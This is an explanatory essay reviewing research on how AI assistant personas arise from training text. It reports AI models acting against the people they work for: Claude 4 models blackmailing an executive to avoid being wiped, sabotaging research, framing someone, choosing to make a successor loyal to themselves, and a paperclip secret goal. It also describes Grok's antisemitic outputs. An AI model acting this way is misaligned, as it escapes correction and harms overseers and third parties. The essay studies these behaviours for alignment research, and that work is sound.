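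Claude also sometimes made up a life for itself. Assadi collected examples, some from Twitter, in which it mentioned a Japanese wife, divorced parents, a home in Thailand and having been a new postdoc. It didn't claim to be a long-haul truck driver or a teenage mother in any of them. Assadi describes Claude as playing an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, California, who can't decide between software engineering and teaching philosophy.

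Assadi doubts that Anthropic chose any of this. The suggested cause is that traits go together in society, so training a model on one brings in others. If developers train a model to care about "human flourishing", it learns both the value and that the speaker comes from a social group that uses that phrase rather than "the improvement of mankind". This is the same kind of inference as the one from archaic bird names to a country with 38 states.

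The collection is too informal to support such a specific portrait. People are more likely to post surprising claims, such as one about a Japanese wife, than dull ones, and nobody counted how often each kind appeared. In another of Assadi's examples, Claude kept suggesting a particular Berkeley café as a setting, but the story was set in Berkeley. Amidei and colleagues also found that models from several developers tended to invent educated people in large American cities when given only a personality questionnaire. Much of Claude's apparent background may therefore be common to chat models and have little to do with Anthropic's choice of words. Asking models from different developers the same questions a few hundred times each would help show how much of that background they share.

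Assadi doesn't consider Claude a crude stereotype, and contrasts it with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025, a new version of Grok called itself "MechaHitler", made antisemitic posts and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a political commentator. xAI then published part of the system prompt, which described Grok as "maximally based" (a term of praise in right-wing internet culture) and unafraid to offend the politically correct. A few weeks earlier, Musk had asked Twitter users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok.

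To see what character such material suggests, Assadi gave it to the base version of Llama 3.1. The prompt contained xAI's published lines and some sample dialogues based on the replies to Musk. Assadi renamed the assistant "Grak" and the company "XYZAI" so that the model wouldn't draw on training data about Grok. Llama's answers about Hitler and two of the people Grok had targeted were much the same as Grok's. Assadi thinks the material suggested the crudest possible stereotype of a far-right internet user, and the model supplied the remaining details.

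Llama 3.1 came out a year before the incident, so it can't have been repeating the news coverage. The trial shows that a model can produce this character without any of xAI's training. It doesn't show that missing detail was the cause, because the prompt combined a thin description with sample dialogues that already expressed extreme opinions. The model could have continued those dialogues in the same spirit without drawing on a stereotype. Running the system prompt and the dialogues separately would show which of them mattered. There is also no public confirmation that xAI trained Grok on the replies.

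### Paperclips and consultants

The clearest example of an AI trope is Claude Opus 4's reply when asked only what made it different from other AI assistants. The model completed a thought about its secret goal with "making paperclips", planned to keep the conversation away from paperclips, and then gave an ordinary, friendly answer.

Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal, and conclude that the model picked a plausible secret for an AI from the stock ones in its training text. That is probably right, but the researchers had written the start of the thought, which already said there was a secret. A person asked to finish that thought for a scheming AI might also write "making paperclips", perhaps as a joke. The reply is good evidence of which AIs the model has read about, but only weak evidence of how the assistant behaves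 when nobody has written part of its thoughts. Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips. That would be stronger evidence, but they don't report how often it happens.

Measurements suggest that the assistant's usual character is much duller than the AIs of fiction. Lu and colleagues studied 275 roles, and those closest to the default assistant included generalist, interpreter, synthesizer and reviewer. The furthest included fools, narcissists and zealots for Gemma and Llama, and poets, pirates and leviathans for Qwen.

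Lu and colleagues also tested what the assistant corresponds to in base models. From the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, they extracted the direction of activity that separates the assistant from other roles:

assistant direction = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the other roles

They added this direction to the activity of the corresponding base models, which then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With more of it added, the speakers were more often therapists or consultants, less often people with a religious purpose, and more likely to describe themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters that base models have already learned, and that it becomes an AI during post-training.

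However, the test was unlikely to bring out the AIs of fiction, because "My job is to" is something a working person would write. The two findings are compatible if the assistant resembles a consultant in everyday conversation and a film AI when the context suggests one. Some conversations do seem to make the assistant less like a consultant. When another model played the user, coding and writing tasks kept the assistant close to its default, but emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI self-awareness moved it away in all three models tested. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma much further from the default, both began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

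### Whether talk of dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

If models fill in thin persona descriptions with what people write about AI, warnings about dangerous AI might help produce dangerous AI. In a reply to a reader, nostalgebraist calls existing writing extremely lopsided, because people describe in inventive detail how an AI could turn on its makers but rarely describe a good AI. The solution nostalgebraist proposes is to add equally specific accounts of the AI that people want, without censoring the warnings.

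Several researchers disagreed in the comments about how much this matters. Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic, accepts most of the essay but expects post-training to overwhelm any such effect. In Hubinger's simplified example, a model can play a good persona or a bad one, and more talk of misaligned AI shifts the balance by "a couple bits or so". A bit here is a doubling of the odds, so the calculation is

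log₂ odds of the bad persona = log₂ odds after pretraining + bits added by post-training

Two bits would turn odds of 1 to 100 into 4 to 100. If post-training then contributed 20 bits in the other direction, it would divide either figure by about a million, and the original difference would hardly matter. (The 20 is only an illustration. Hubinger's estimate is that post-training is many orders of magnitude stronger.)

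Vivek Hebbar doubts that training works enough like this formula for the comparison to hold, and thinks it reduces the worry by half at most. Even if training does follow the formula, post-training adds bits only when the two personas would behave differently in the situations it covers. If a loyal assistant and a treacherous one give identical answers to every training question, no number of those questions can separate them. The odds after pretraining then determine which one appears in a situation that training didn't cover.

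Sam Marks, also of Anthropic, agrees with Hubinger that positive writing about AI would help only a little. Developers will sometimes mistakenly reward bad behaviour, such as cheating on a programming test, and that will undermine a good character whatever the model has read. Users can also tell a deployed model, truthfully or not, that the people around it are hostile.

The pseudonymous commenter janus worries more about the records earlier AIs leave behind. Janus's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, famous for its hostile and emotional messages. If later models tend to imitate Sydney and developers penalise every mention of it, the models may learn to hide the resemblance, and the habit of hiding things could spread to other subjects. Janus would prefer that developers train models to discuss Sydney openly and explain how they differ from it.

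Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the central claim by training small models (6.9 billion parameters, about 550 billion tokens each) from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with those about villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions, choosing badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

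The test gave the model the role of an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
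| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows support nostalgebraist's concern, since removing the usual writing about AI made the models choose better. They also fit Hubinger's estimate. The odds of a misaligned choice in the covered scenarios were 45 to 55 with that writing and 31 to 69 without it, a ratio of about 1.8, or slightly less than one bit. Adding text about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, about three bits.

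These differences persisted after post-training. When Tice and colleagues gave every version the same post-training and a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the safety part of this post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous user requests, so it hardly covered situations like those in the test. Leading developers also do far more post-training. The result shows that pretraining can matter where post-training has a gap, but it is weaker evidence about models trained specifically on such choices.

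Some of the results don't fit the simple idea that warnings about AI are self-fulfilling. Guessing would produce misaligned choices 50% of the time, so the 45% rate after training on ordinary text may partly reflect a small model choosing nearly at random. Adding thousands of documents per scenario about badly behaved AIs raised the rate by only six percentage points, and didn't raise it at all in scenarios the documents didn't cover. After post-training, the model trained on those documents behaved better than the one that wasn't, perhaps because examples of bad behaviour make it easier to train away. However, the harm persisted when the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining.

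On personality tests addressed to "an artificial intelligence", the version trained without AI text gave answers closer to chance than the version trained on ordinary text. It also showed more of the dark traits, such as psychopathy, probably because its answers were closer to chance. Without writing about AI to learn from, the model seems to have attached little meaning to "AI" and to have given answers closer to noise than to a stereotype. Ordinary text apparently contains both a treacherous AI character, which makes the model's high-stakes choices worse, and a milder one, which gives decent answers to personality questions.

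### Blackmail under another name

The largest published experiments on an actual product come from Anthropic. In 2025, its researchers had put models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the assistant learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including the Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

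In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain and fix this behaviour. They came to think that post-training hadn't covered the situation, rather than that it had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, while the blackmail scenario had it acting alone with tools. On their account, the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. This is the gap in the bits formula. Hubinger and Marks, who had both expected post-training to matter most, contributed to the work.

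One test of the idea changed only the AI's name in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. A name is a very thin description, but post-training had attached a lot of behaviour to this one, much as decades of comics have done for Batman, while any other name suggested only a generic AI in a story. The name Claude might also have made the model suspect a test, since a scenario about Claude is more likely to come from Anthropic.

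The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They had a base model write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then gave it some ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than a version trained without the stories in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. None of the stories was specifically about situations like these.

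A larger mixture of stories and invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution worked better, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a Haiku-class model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models, which several generations of Claude have since replaced.

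About 12,000 of the added stories showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts in detail. Many were about ordinary conversations with users. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues think the psychological detail matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

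One result suggests that a model can learn a rich description of a character without fully taking on that character. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. The gap remained when the chat training included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues also found it in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had apparently learned some of the material as knowledge about somebody called Claude, and they didn't always apply it when speaking for themselves. A prompt that begins "You are Ray Pruitt" makes clear who is speaking, whereas a model trained on documents about Claude has to work out that it is Claude.

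These experiments support the claim that the assistant's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on what the model has read about AIs. They don't establish that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people, which Kutasov and colleagues consider likely but didn't test directly. The scenario would also suit a thriller with no AI in it, in which an employee about to lose everything finds out that the boss is having an affair. A writer who mentions the affair usually means to use it. Testing this explanation would only require changing the AI in the prompt to a human secretary in Kyle's office. If models wrote blackmail just as often, it would be a trope of this kind of plot rather than of stories about AIs.

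### Richer text or better behaviour

The successful documents described the assistant in more detail than "helpful, honest and harmless" and described it behaving well. Either the detail or the good behaviour could have reduced the blackmail. If the assistant's worst behaviour comes from missing detail in its description, a fuller account of its character should help because it leaves fewer gaps for tropes to fill. But if models simply imitate the AIs they read about, a thin account of a good AI might work equally well if it were repeated often enough.

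The experiment by Tice and colleagues varied how the AIs in the text behaved while keeping the amount of text almost equal. Each covered scenario had on average 2,780 documents about AIs that chose badly and 2,815 about AIs that chose well, in the same range of formats. The outcomes were 51% and 9%, so the conduct of the AIs in the text clearly matters. But the experiment didn't compare a thin and a rich account of the same good AI.

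Their results with fiction suggest that length should not be treated as richness. In one trial, they rewrote out-of-copyright novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. This produced 5,219 pieces totaling 881 million tokens, or about 169,000 tokens each. In another, they used nearly 29,000 shorter stories about a virtuous character with a specially created name. Both reduced misaligned choices far less than the short, dense documents did. Those documents dealt with the same kinds of decision as the test, while much of a novel is plot and scenery. As in the survey experiments, relevance seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail.

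Kutasov and colleagues' stories helped, even though they also weren't about the test situations. But their model was much more capable, and their stories closely followed a constitution and often explained the character's reasons. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, their findings can't show which kind of story works.

A different experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* comes closer to isolating the effect of richness. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant was tempted to misbehave and didn't. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reflect on its values, and removed the instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still refused to misbehave every time, but explained why in more depth. Training on them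 lowered the rate to about 3%. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

The assistant therefore made the same outward choice in both sets, and the set that gave its reasons more fully worked much better. However, the extra instructions also asked for honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, so the second assistant may have been a better character as well as a more fully described one. Transcripts in which it reasoned at equal length about something else, such as the technical details of the task, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

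Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, varied the detail of a character description while keeping the target behaviour fixed. They wanted models to be cautious with money and other resources to a specific degree, which they defined by the utility of an amount x in dollars:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at about $38. It should therefore prefer a guaranteed $40 to the coin flip, but it should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5.

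The researchers wrote 12 constitutions for this character, each with 8 to 13 traits and zero, two or four worked examples. Each constitution either described the agent ("I am risk-averse") or gave it procedures for making decisions, and half also listed values of the utility function. For each one, the researchers trained a model to match the answers of a copy that had the constitution in its prompt, without seeing the constitution itself. They did this with two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters.

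More detail didn't reliably help. Worked examples usually made the models, especially the Gemma models, choose the intended option less often, and listing utility values had mixed effects. In all four models, describing the agent worked better than giving it procedures. The amount of training and the choice of model made the most difference overall.

This result is useful to anyone writing a constitution, but it doesn't supply the missing control. All the added detail concerned one trait, so even the longest version didn't specify the agent's humour, loyalties or history. Dhoot and colleagues also didn't look for tropes, but they did find that all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the constitutions weren't meant to teach. The models could have been filling in a personality to go with caution, or the change could be a side effect of the training. The researchers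 report the change as an average over the 12 constitutions, which doesn't show whether the more detailed ones caused less of it.

A controlled experiment would train each copy of a base model on a different set of documents, with all sets equal in length. In the first three sets, an AI would make the same good decisions in the same situations. The first set would attribute every decision to the AI being helpful, honest and harmless. The second would describe a particular character whose reasons, habits and history bear on those decisions. The third would include just as much personal detail, but only about matters such as music and cafés. A fourth set could give the character from the second set equally detailed reasons for bad decisions, to check that detail alone doesn't improve behaviour.

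After identical post-training, the researchers would test the models in situations that none of the documents covered. They would also give each model the opening about a secret goal several hundred times and count how often it mentioned paperclips or other stock motives, such as self-preservation and world domination. If a rich description works by leaving less room for tropes, models trained on the second set should do better on both measures than those trained on the first. If examples of good behavior are enough, the two groups should do about equally well. An improvement with the third set would suggest that any specific character displaces the AI of fiction, even a character described mainly by its taste in music.

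Tice and colleagues' work suggests that a small version would take little compute. Each of their full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs only in the final billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total, worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late addition and 13.2% with the documents included throughout. At the same compute per token, that final stage would take under 40 chip-hours for each set of documents, not counting post-training.
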